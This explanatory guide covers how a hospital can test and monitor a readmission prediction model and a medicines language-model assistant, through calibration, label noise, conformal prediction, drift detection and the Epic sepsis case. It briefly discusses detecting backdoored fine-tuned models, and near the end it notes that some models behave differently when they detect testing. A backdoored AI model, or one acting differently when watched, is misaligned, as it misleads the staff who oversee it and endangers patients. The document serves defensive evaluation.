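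Testers can also detect a backdoor without finding its trigger, by measuring how fine-tuning changed the model's weights (its internal numbers). Yang and colleagues saw larger weights in poisoned models, but note that a single model's weights mean little without clean models for comparison. Even that comparison can mislead if the models were trained differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found that one such test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. However, the threshold for one family of models was based on a single clean model.

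A hospital that uses a model over the internet can't run these searches because it has no access to the model's weights. It can ask the developer which kinds of backdoor they searched for, how many planted backdoors they found, and how many clean models they used to measure false alarms.

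## Checking whether the model's confidence can be relied on

A hospital that uses a model to make a prediction for every patient has to decide which predictions a nurse should check. The usual rule is to act on the predictions the model is confident about and have a nurse check the rest. Poor training data makes this rule more necessary because the model makes more mistakes, but also riskier because the model's confidence comes from the same faulty records as its predictions.

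### Two reasons to be unsure

*Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Newen, 2025) describes the two usual types of uncertainty: aleatoric, which comes from inherent randomness, and epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Suppose 2,000 past patients closely resemble a new one, and half of them came back. A predicted risk of 50% is then about as good as the hospital can get from its 20 features, and another 10,000 records would hardly change it. If only three past patients resemble the new one, and two came back, the true risk could be almost anything, and more records would help a lot.

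Careless labelling looks like extra randomness, and collecting more records from the same clerks won't reduce it.

A single probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty produced it. To find out, the hospital can train 20 models, each on a different random sample of the archive. If all 20 estimate a patient's risk at about 50%, similar patients in the archive had different outcomes. If the estimates range from 10% to 90%, the archive probably holds too few similar patients. Neither pattern will appear for patients across the river, because all 20 models will have learned the same false labels.

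### Comparing predicted risks with outcomes

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should come back. The hospital can check this on the 400 archive records that staff rechecked by hand, using predictions from a model that did not train on them. Suppose the patients fall into three groups:

| Group | Patients | Average predicted risk | Readmitted, by archive label | Readmitted, by reference label |
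|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 300 | 5% | 12 (4%) | 3 (1%) |
| Middle | 50 | 16% | 8 (16%) | 12 (24%) |
| High risk | 50 | 38% | 20 (40%) | 33 (66%) |

A reliability diagram plots the average predicted risk of each group against the share who came back. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|

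With the archive's labels, this is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.125 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.02, or 0.01. With the reference labels, it is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.125 × 0.08 + 0.125 × 0.28, or 0.075. The predictions look wrong by one percentage point on average with the archive's labels, but the reference labels show they are wrong by 7.5. The largest gap is in the high-risk group, where two-thirds of the patients came back. That figure has a margin of error of 13 points, so chance doesn't explain a gap of 28 points.

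ECE has other weaknesses. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group, so the result depends on how the tester draws the groups. A model can also have an ECE of zero without being able to tell one patient from another. This happens if it predicts a 12% risk for everybody and 12% of patients come back.

The Brier score catches this. It is the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²

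where the outcome is 1 for a patient who came back and 0 for one who didn't. Lower is better. The model that predicts 12% for everybody scores 0.106. The hospital's model scores about 0.070 with the reference labels, because it separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones even though its risks are wrong. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, explain, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true belief. If a patient's risk is 30%, predicting 30% costs 0.21 on average, while predicting 10% costs 0.25.

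### Recalibrating when the labels are wrong

If a model is badly calibrated, developers often fit a curve that converts its probabilities into observed rates, without retraining the model. Fitting this curve to the archive's labels would change almost nothing, because the model's probabilities already match them. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that, in general, probabilities that match noisy labels are not calibrated for the clean ones.

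Recalibration can also make a sound model worse. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, trained models on four tables of data with the original labels, then recalibrated them using labels from simulated annotators who made mistakes. They tested three recalibration methods on each table, and expected calibration error (ECE) against the original labels rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On census records about income, one method raised it from 0.066 to 0.123. Adding more examples doesn't generally remove the bias caused by the annotators' mistakes, and neither does taking a majority vote among the annotators.

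Their correction takes the formula for training with known label errors and turns it round. With the hospital's error rates, it is

true rate = (labelled rate − 0.034) / (0.583 − 0.034)

This raises the archive's 40% for the high-risk group to 67%, close to the true 66%. In Hanada and Futami's experiment, the corrected methods improved calibration in 11 of the 12 comparisons and lowered the ECE on the income data to 0.024. If three or more annotators make independent mistakes, the method can estimate the error rates without any true labels.

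But the formula makes the same assumption about label errors as confident learning, and that assumption fails across the river. There, the formula changes the recorded 4% to 1%, which is further from the true 10%.

*LWCal* (2026) instead gives less weight to labels that the model's predictions contradict. This suits data with scattered labelling mistakes, but if the model has already learned the archive's errors, its predictions will contradict the correct labels, and the method will give those less weight.

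### Choosing which cases to pass to a person

In selective prediction, a model handles only the cases it is confident about. Suppose a hospital uses a model to clear patients who need no follow-up, and a nurse reviews everyone else. To choose the confidence cut-off, the hospital sorts patients by the model's confidence and plots the error rate against the share of cases the model handles. An error here is a cleared patient who comes back.

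| Groups the model clears | Share of patients | Errors, by archive label | Errors, by reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 75% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Low and middle | 87.5% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10.0% | 12.0% |

If the hospital will accept errors in 5% of cleared cases, it would clear only the low-risk group based on the archive's labels and send 100 patients to a nurse. Based on the reference labels, it could also clear the middle group, which would halve the nurse's work. The 4.3% error rate could be as high as 6.4%, so the hospital should confirm it on new patients first. The number of nurses may instead determine how many patients the hospital clears. If they can review only 50 patients in every 400, the curve shows how many errors the hospital will have to accept.

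The average also hides how the errors are distributed among patients. Suppose the low-risk group includes all 40 patients from across the river, and all three errors are among them. Their error rate is 7.5%, compared with zero for the rest of the group. Because the model is confident in its wrong predictions for these three patients, they are among the last that a nurse would see, however carefully the hospital sets the cut-off. Sending nurses a small random sample of the confident cases would give the hospital a chance of noticing such errors.

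### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. To get 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets contain the true answer, the hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Take 99 patients with reference labels whom the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
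2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. If the model gave "not readmitted" a probability of 80% and the patient stayed home, the score is 0.20. High scores mean that the outcome surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 is 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, include every label whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

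A patient with a predicted risk of 5% gets only the label "not readmitted". A patient with a risk of 40% gets both "readmitted" and "not readmitted", and the hospital can send that case to a nurse.

If the new patient and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that the 100 cases could have arrived in any order with equal probability, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model will produce many sets containing both labels.

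The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. With any one sample of 99, the real coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. The failures may also all fall on one group. If 88% of patients are not readmitted and the sets cover all of them, the hospital reaches 90% overall while covering only one in six of those who are readmitted. The hospital can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each label, but it would then need about 825 reference labels to include 99 readmitted patients.

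### What wrong labels do to the guarantee

Whether coverage stays at or above the guaranteed level depends on the direction of the labelling errors. Suppose clerks wrongly mark five of the 99 calibration patients as readmitted when they stayed home, as the model expected. Those patients' scores change from low to high, so the score that was 95th smallest becomes the 90th. The threshold rises, the prediction sets grow, and real coverage is about 95%. The hospital sends more cases to nurses than it needs to, but the guarantee still holds.

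If five readmitted patients to whom the model gave a low probability of readmission are wrongly marked "not readmitted", five of the highest scores become low ones. The 90th smallest score is then the one that used to be 85th, so real coverage falls to about 85%.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, found that label errors can raise or lower coverage. They calibrated an image classifier with labels from single annotators, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of pictures. Measured against the majority's labels, coverage rose from 90% to about 93%. In an experiment on artificial data, random label changes also raised coverage, but changing labels from the rarest class to the most common lowered it. The researchers conclude that users can generally feel safe with noisy labels. The hospital shouldn't, because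 most of its errors change the rare label to the common one, a pattern the researchers note is not unusual in medicine.

The crudest correction is to set a higher coverage target than necessary. If at most 5% of the calibration labels are wrong, sets that cover 95% of the recorded labels must cover at least 90% of the true ones. If up to 8% are wrong, the same 90% guarantee requires a 98% target, and many more sets would contain both labels. Einbinder and colleagues discuss a formal version of this correction but doubt that it is very useful, partly because the amount of noise is hard to estimate.

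*Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a more precise method that uses a known rate of label errors. The method scores the calibration cases with their noisy labels, works out the share of true scores that would fall below each possible threshold, and picks the threshold where that share reaches 90%. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends the method to errors that are more common between some classes than others. The method assumes that, among patients with the same true outcome, errors don't depend on the patient's record, so it would fail across the river, where they do.

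### What new kinds of patient do to the guarantee

The guarantee can fail when the patients change, even if the labels are correct. Suppose the sets cover 92% of patients who live nearby and 72% of those who live across the river. Overall coverage is 90% if one patient in ten lives across the river, but only 82% at a clinic where half of them do.

If only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital can give the calibration patients from across the river more weight, so that they count for half the total weight when it chooses the threshold. This doesn't help if the same kind of patient now has a different chance of returning, for instance because home visits have begun. The hospital can then adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, raising it after each failure and lowering it slightly after each success, so that failures stay near 10% over time. But each readmission outcome takes 30 days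 to arrive, and if the outcomes come from the old script, the adjustment will maintain coverage of the script's labels instead of the true ones.

### Confidence in language models

A tester can estimate a language model's confidence by combining the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, by asking it for a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer appears. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these methods are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Patients who use the hospital's medicines assistant see only the text of its answers, not the token probabilities.

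Token probabilities measure how likely an answer's wording is, given the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the prompt used to measure its probability. The paper reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Token probability scored 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70, so it did better than token probability only when the prompt was the bare question.

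Stated confidence is often too high. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 questions with four options each, including some that only a person who had been in a particular place could answer. Guessing every answer and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

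Overconfidence persists in later models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. Across models from six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of about 80% or more.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be wider on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved only 10% of them. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. Even so, it tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve, so its confidence could help someone choose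 which to try first.

Accuracy affects these measures, so comparisons between models need care. If two models always state 95% confidence, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 65%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they express confidence in the same way. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several methods to compare pairs of models, including looking only at questions that both got right or both got wrong, and often found that the model that had seemed better calibrated was the worse one.

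On medical questions, a model may also be confident before it has enough information. A patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever might have appendicitis, but the diagnosis becomes less likely if he then mentions watery diarrhoea. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 ways of measuring confidence while revealing between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. Some methods based on stated confidence did better on two data sets but were markedly weaker than the other types on a third. The hospital therefore has to test the methods on its own patients' questions, with answers that a pharmacist has checked, rather than pick one from a published ranking.

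### Why agreement does not prove truth

Agreement among repeated answers is an attractive measure because it needs no access to the model's internals. It works when a model is guessing, since guesses tend to vary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used results from 53 people who each asked models the same questions 50 times. On difficult science questions, agreement was usually correlated with correctness, but only weakly. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the answers were the same. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate.

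Fifty answers from one model aren't independent, because they all come from the same parameters and training text. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure based on agreement detected varying errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.88, but repeated errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The ROC-AUC for token probability also fell, from 0.82 to 0.63. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors.

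Step-by-step reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two models with and without reasoning, leaving their parameters unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the rise in matching errors didn't clearly reduce the overall benefit of majority voting. In 280 combinations of method, model and test, giving more weight to confident answers never reliably improved on a plain vote.

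Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models, at least the smaller ones, chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Two models may both have learned the outdated drug warning from the web, so a pharmacist should still compare the assistant's answers with the current leaflet.

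## Monitoring the system in use

A model that passes its tests can still fail later, because patients, staff and software keep changing. To notice a failure, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes. But each outcome takes 30 days to arrive, staff can phone only some of the patients, and the hospital may never hear about those who went elsewhere. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the lack of good reference labels among the barriers to monitoring.

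Outcomes that arrive early can also mislead. The hospital may learn on day 3 that a patient has been readmitted, but it can't know until day 30 that a patient hasn't. If it scores every outcome known so far, the sample will contain too many readmissions. It should wait until all of a month's discharges have passed the 30-day mark and score them together.

### Four layers of monitoring

Because outcomes come late, the hospital should also watch for earlier signs of trouble.

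| Layer | What the hospital checks | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Whether each record obeys the rules used to check the archive | Seconds | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Input drift | Whether recent patients differ from earlier ones | Days or weeks | Changes in what happens to the same kind of patient |
| Output drift | Whether the model flags more or fewer patients than before | Days or weeks | Errors that leave the total unchanged |
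| Performance | Whether predictions match sampled or delayed outcomes | A month or more | Problems in small groups |

Only the last layer measures whether the predictions are true. The others show where to look.

### Three kinds of change

**Covariate shift** means that the mix of patients' features changes, but patients with the same features are as likely to come back as before. For example, the hospital might start to receive more patients over 80.

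**Label shift** means that an outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. It would be wrong to assume covariate shift here, because a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic.

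**Concept drift** means that cases with the same features now have a different chance of the outcome. This would happen, for example, if home visits began to prevent half of all readmissions.

The hospital can detect covariate shift without labels by comparing old and new inputs. Covariate shift and label shift both usually change the inputs and predictions, so the hospital needs outside knowledge to tell which has occurred. Concept drift can leave both unchanged. After the home visits begin, for example, the patients' ages, diagnoses and predicted risks may all stay the same, and the hospital can learn only from the outcomes that the predictions are too high.

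### Measuring drift

Banks often use the population stability index, or PSI, to check whether loan applicants have changed. Suppose 50% of the patients in the hospital's archive are under 65, 30% are 65 to 79, and 20% are 80 or older. Last month the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The three groups contribute 0.022, 0 and 0.041, which add up to 0.063.

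*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. By either rule, the hospital's patients have not changed substantially, although the share aged 80 or older has risen by half.

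These cut-offs ignore the size of the sample. If nothing has changed, the index still averages about

(number of groups − 1) × (1 / old patients + 1 / new patients)

With three groups, 10,000 old patients and 700 new ones, the index would average 0.003 if nothing had changed, and it would exceed 0.009 only one time in twenty. The 0.063 is therefore almost certainly a real change. With ten groups and 100 new patients, again with no real change, the index would average 0.09 and exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, so that users can test for drift instead of relying on fixed cut-offs.

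It also warns that one small group can dominate the index. If a rare diagnosis rises from 0.5% to 4% of patients, it adds 0.073 to the index, more than the whole change in ages. A diagnosis that never appeared in the archive makes the index infinite. The hospital can avoid this by combining rare diagnoses into one group.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares patients' ages without sorting them into groups. At every age, it calculates the share of earlier patients who are that age or younger and the same share for new patients, then takes the largest gap between the two. Here the gap is at least 10 percentage points, because 50% of the earlier patients and 40% of the new ones are under 65. With these sample sizes, chance alone would produce a gap above 5.3 points about one time in twenty. The test suits numbers such as age or blood results, but not diagnoses, which have no natural order.

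Both measures compare one feature at a time, so they would miss a change in which the numbers of elderly patients and emergency admissions stay the same but most of the emergency patients are now elderly. The hospital can detect such changes by training a second model to tell old records from new ones. The hospital takes 700 of each, trains the model on half of them and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the model will be right about half the time. If it is right for 392 of the 700 test records, or 56%, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The hospital has to leave out dates and record numbers because they would reveal which records are new.

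In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting drift, using small pictures that they had altered or resampled. The best method compared an existing classifier's outputs on old and new pictures. A separate model, trained to tell old pictures from new ones, helped to work out what had changed and whether it mattered. They suggest having people label the cases this model most confidently identifies as new, then checking whether the original classifier gets them right. If the readmission model is still right about the patients picked out this way, the drift is probably harmless.

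### When the baseline is wrong

A drift alarm shows that new data differ from old data, and if the old data were poor, the change may be an improvement. If the laboratory repairs its computer link and the share of blank kidney tests falls from half to 5%, the PSI for blank and filled results is about 1.3, five times the cut-off for a substantial change. The records have improved, but the alarm is still useful because a model trained on data with gaps may do worse once the gaps are filled.

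The opposite case is more dangerous. If the old script also labels new patients, the recorded readmission rate across the river will stay at 4% instead of the true 10%, and monitoring will not raise an alarm. If the other hospital later starts sharing its admissions, the recorded rate will jump to 10%, which will look like concept drift although the patients have not changed. Gopinath and colleagues' warning about faults that become part of the baseline applies to both cases.

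The hospital therefore needs two baselines. The archive shows whether new inputs differ from those the model learned from. A recent sample with reference labels shows how accurate the model was when monitoring began.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new cases before the outcomes arrive. The simplest uses the average probability the model gives its predictions, so an average confidence of 91% gives an estimated accuracy of 91%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that this estimate is usually too high when the data have changed. It proposes adjusting the model's accuracy on labelled cases by the change in average confidence. If the model was right on 89% of labelled cases with an average confidence of 93%, a fall in confidence to 91% gives an estimate of 87%.

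Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence cut-off to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled cases. They set the cut-off so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The hospital's model is 89% accurate on the labelled cases, so the cut-off is set where 89% of them exceed it. If 84% of new cases exceed it, the model's estimated accuracy on those cases is 84%.

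On new sets of ImageNet pictures, one version of this method was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. But on four data sets that included kinds of object missing from the training data, its average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, compared with 21.6 to 29.9 for average confidence. The hospital would face the same difficulty with patients from a new rural clinic.

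A third method assumes label shift. Suppose reference labels show that the readmission model flags 60% of patients who come back and 7% of those who don't. Then

readmission rate = (share flagged − 0.07) / (0.60 − 0.07)

This has the same form as the correction for known label errors, with the model in place of the clerks. If the share flagged rises from 13.4% to 17.6%, the estimated readmission rate rises from 12% to 20%, and accuracy falls from 89.0% to 86.4%. Lipton and colleagues show that the method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate. It fails if the model flags readmitted patients and other patients equally often, because the formula then divides by zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out a confidence interval for the estimated rate.

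Under covariate shift, the same rise in flags implies a lower readmission rate. Previously, 54% of flagged patients and 5.5% of the others were readmitted. If those rates haven't changed, the new readmission rate is 14%, not 20%. The predictions fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of shift.

| Method | Assumption | A case where it fails |
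|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Stated probabilities match outcomes for new patients | The laboratory changes its units, and the extreme values make the model more confident and less accurate |
| Confidence cut-off | The share of cases above the cut-off still equals the share the model gets right | Home visits prevent readmissions, so accuracy changes while confidence stays the same |
| Label-shift correction | Patients with the same outcome look as they did before | The change of units makes the model flag 30% of patients, and the formula gives a readmission rate of 43% |

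*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most research on these methods makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, changes can happen together. For example, the average age of patients may rise in the same month that the laboratory changes its units.

These estimates are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends manual review or more labelling if the estimated performance falls below an acceptable level, different confidence scores disagree, or the outcome seems to have become much more or less common. A reassuring estimate is weaker evidence because it cannot rule out concept drift.

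### Setting alarms

If the hospital tests 20 features every day, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each day (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). Staff will soon ignore the alarms. Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one falls to about 5% a day, which is still about 18 a year. Testing once a month would reduce that to fewer than one a year, but the hospital might take weeks to notice a broken laboratory link.

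The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. The hospital can check this by running the monitor on data from past months with no known problems, then on copies of that data with injected faults, such as the wrong kidney-test units for 10% of patients. This shows how many false alarms to expect and how long each fault would go unnoticed.

Large samples create a different problem, because trivial changes become statistically significant. With 8,400 new patients, a gap of just over two percentage points is significant under the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The hospital should therefore also set a minimum size of change. This threshold should be lower for missing values in the model's most important feature than for a change in a feature it barely uses.

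For each alarm, the hospital should also decide in advance who investigates, how quickly, and when to stop using the model. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan was when a monitor detected an anomaly.

### Choosing cases for people to check

Suppose the hospital discharges 700 patients a month, the model flags 100 of them, and staff can phone 100. If staff phone 50 flagged patients and 50 others, they might find that 27 of the flagged patients and 3 of the others came back. These numbers need weighting, because staff reached half of the flagged patients but only one in twelve of the rest.

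| | Discharged | Phoned | Came back, among those phoned | Estimated total who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 27 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 50 | 3 | 36 |

The model therefore found about 54 of 90 readmissions, a recall of 60%. Without weighting, recall would appear to be 27 out of 30, or 90%. The estimate of 36 missed readmissions is very uncertain because it depends on three patients, so the true recall could be from about 35% to 85%. Staff should make more of their calls to patients the model didn't flag, and combine several months of results before judging recall.

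According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), detecting a change in how often patients come back takes fewer labels than detecting concept drift. The paper recommends sampling from each important patient group, which would also ensure that some calls go across the river. The hospital can add the patients who look least like those in the archive, but it should report them separately because they don't represent all patients.

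Using outcomes already on file is cheaper but riskier. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied intensive-care records in which outcomes such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, were known only if a doctor had ordered the test. Doctors presumably order it more often when they suspect a problem. When the researchers applied a model from one hospital to others, they found that correcting only for the missing outcomes, or only for differences between the hospitals' patients, could misrepresent its performance.

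### A sepsis model that fell short

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much local checking can matter. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* says Epic built and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters.

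Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The ROC-AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged about 840 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a recall of 33%. It also flagged about 6,100 stays without sepsis, so its precision was 12%.

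Poor performance in use may have causes other than drift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used an imprecise definition of sepsis based on billing codes. A model can do well on such labels but badly on a clinical definition. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

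Drift may have added to the problem later. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

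In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one that suits one hospital may be wrong for another. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

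The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, but most evaluations use only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.86 with that method and 0.62 when every prediction is counted. Precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for each true one. The figures that count every prediction would be more relevant to a nurse who has to answer every alert.

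### When predictions affect the labels

Once staff act on a model's predictions, their actions affect the outcomes in new records. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of readmission. The model flags them, a nurse visits them, and the visits prevent half of the readmissions, so 20 patients are readmitted. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without noting the visits, the model will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If the cut-off for a visit is 30%, those patients will get no visits, and 40 in every 100 will be readmitted.

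The hospital should record who received a visit, so that it can estimate patients' risk without one. This is hard if every flagged patient gets a visit, because there are then no similar unvisited patients to compare them with. If there are too few nurses to visit everyone near the cut-off, the hospital can randomly choose which of those patients to visit. It then doesn't have to withhold any visits it could have provided to make the comparison.

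Predictions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ damage. They warn that an alert may prompt those orders and help create the label that makes the alert correct. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the new version arrived, which they find reassuring. But the hospitals had been using the old version, and its alerts may already have affected the earlier rates.

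The feedback loop is strongest when the model's predictions are used directly as labels. If the hospital fills in missing outcomes with these predictions, the next model will learn the old one's errors. If it tests the old model on the same labels, the measured accuracy will be 100%. The hospital should therefore record the source of each label and test only on labels obtained independently of the model.

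### Monitoring language models

The hospital's medicines assistant is harder to monitor, because its answers have no simple outcome to check them against after 30 days. Rao and colleagues collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They describe a field without trusted standards, where practitioners often don't know what to measure. Suppliers release new versions quickly, and human reviewers may not keep up. Participants also asked how to combine human review with grading by a second language model. Their report does not measure how often systems in use get worse.

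The four layers still apply. The hospital can check that the assistant has retrieved the current leaflet, watch for new topics in patients' questions, and track how often it declines to answer. A pharmacist can measure accuracy by checking a random sample of conversations each week. Complaints are useful for finding serious errors but not for estimating how often they occur. As one workshop participant noted, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

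The hospital should also ask the assistant a fixed set of questions, several times each, every week and whenever the supplier announces a new version. Patients' questions change from week to week, so a fixed set makes it easier to tell whether the assistant has changed. The questions should look like real ones, because some models can detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently. If another language model grades the answers, a new version of the grader can change the score even if the assistant hasn't changed. The hospital can check for this by having the new grader mark a batch of old answers that a pharmacist has already graded.

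## Using explanations to find faults in a model and its data

A test or a monitor can show that the hospital's model gets too many patients wrong, but not which columns or old records are to blame. Explanation methods can help narrow this down. Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, such as age and the kidney test. Training-data attribution looks for the past records that led to the prediction. Both describe the model, not the patients, so if the model has learned something false, an accurate explanation will include the same falsehood.

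### Crediting the inputs

The best-known method of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for sharing the winnings of a team game among its players. Software called SHAP applies it to models. Suppose the hospital's model predicts a 40% risk for a man with a recent emergency admission and a high kidney result, and these are its only two inputs:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
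|---|---|
| Neither | 12% |
| Emergency admission only | 20% |
| Kidney result only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

The emergency admission adds 8 points if the model receives it first and 24 if the model receives it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 16. The kidney result adds 4 or 20 points, an average of 12. The two values sum to 28 points, the difference between 12% and 40%.

With more features, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. Twenty features have about a million combinations (2²⁰), and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond twenty features. Software can instead average over a random sample of orders. For models built from decision trees, a faster method gives exact values.

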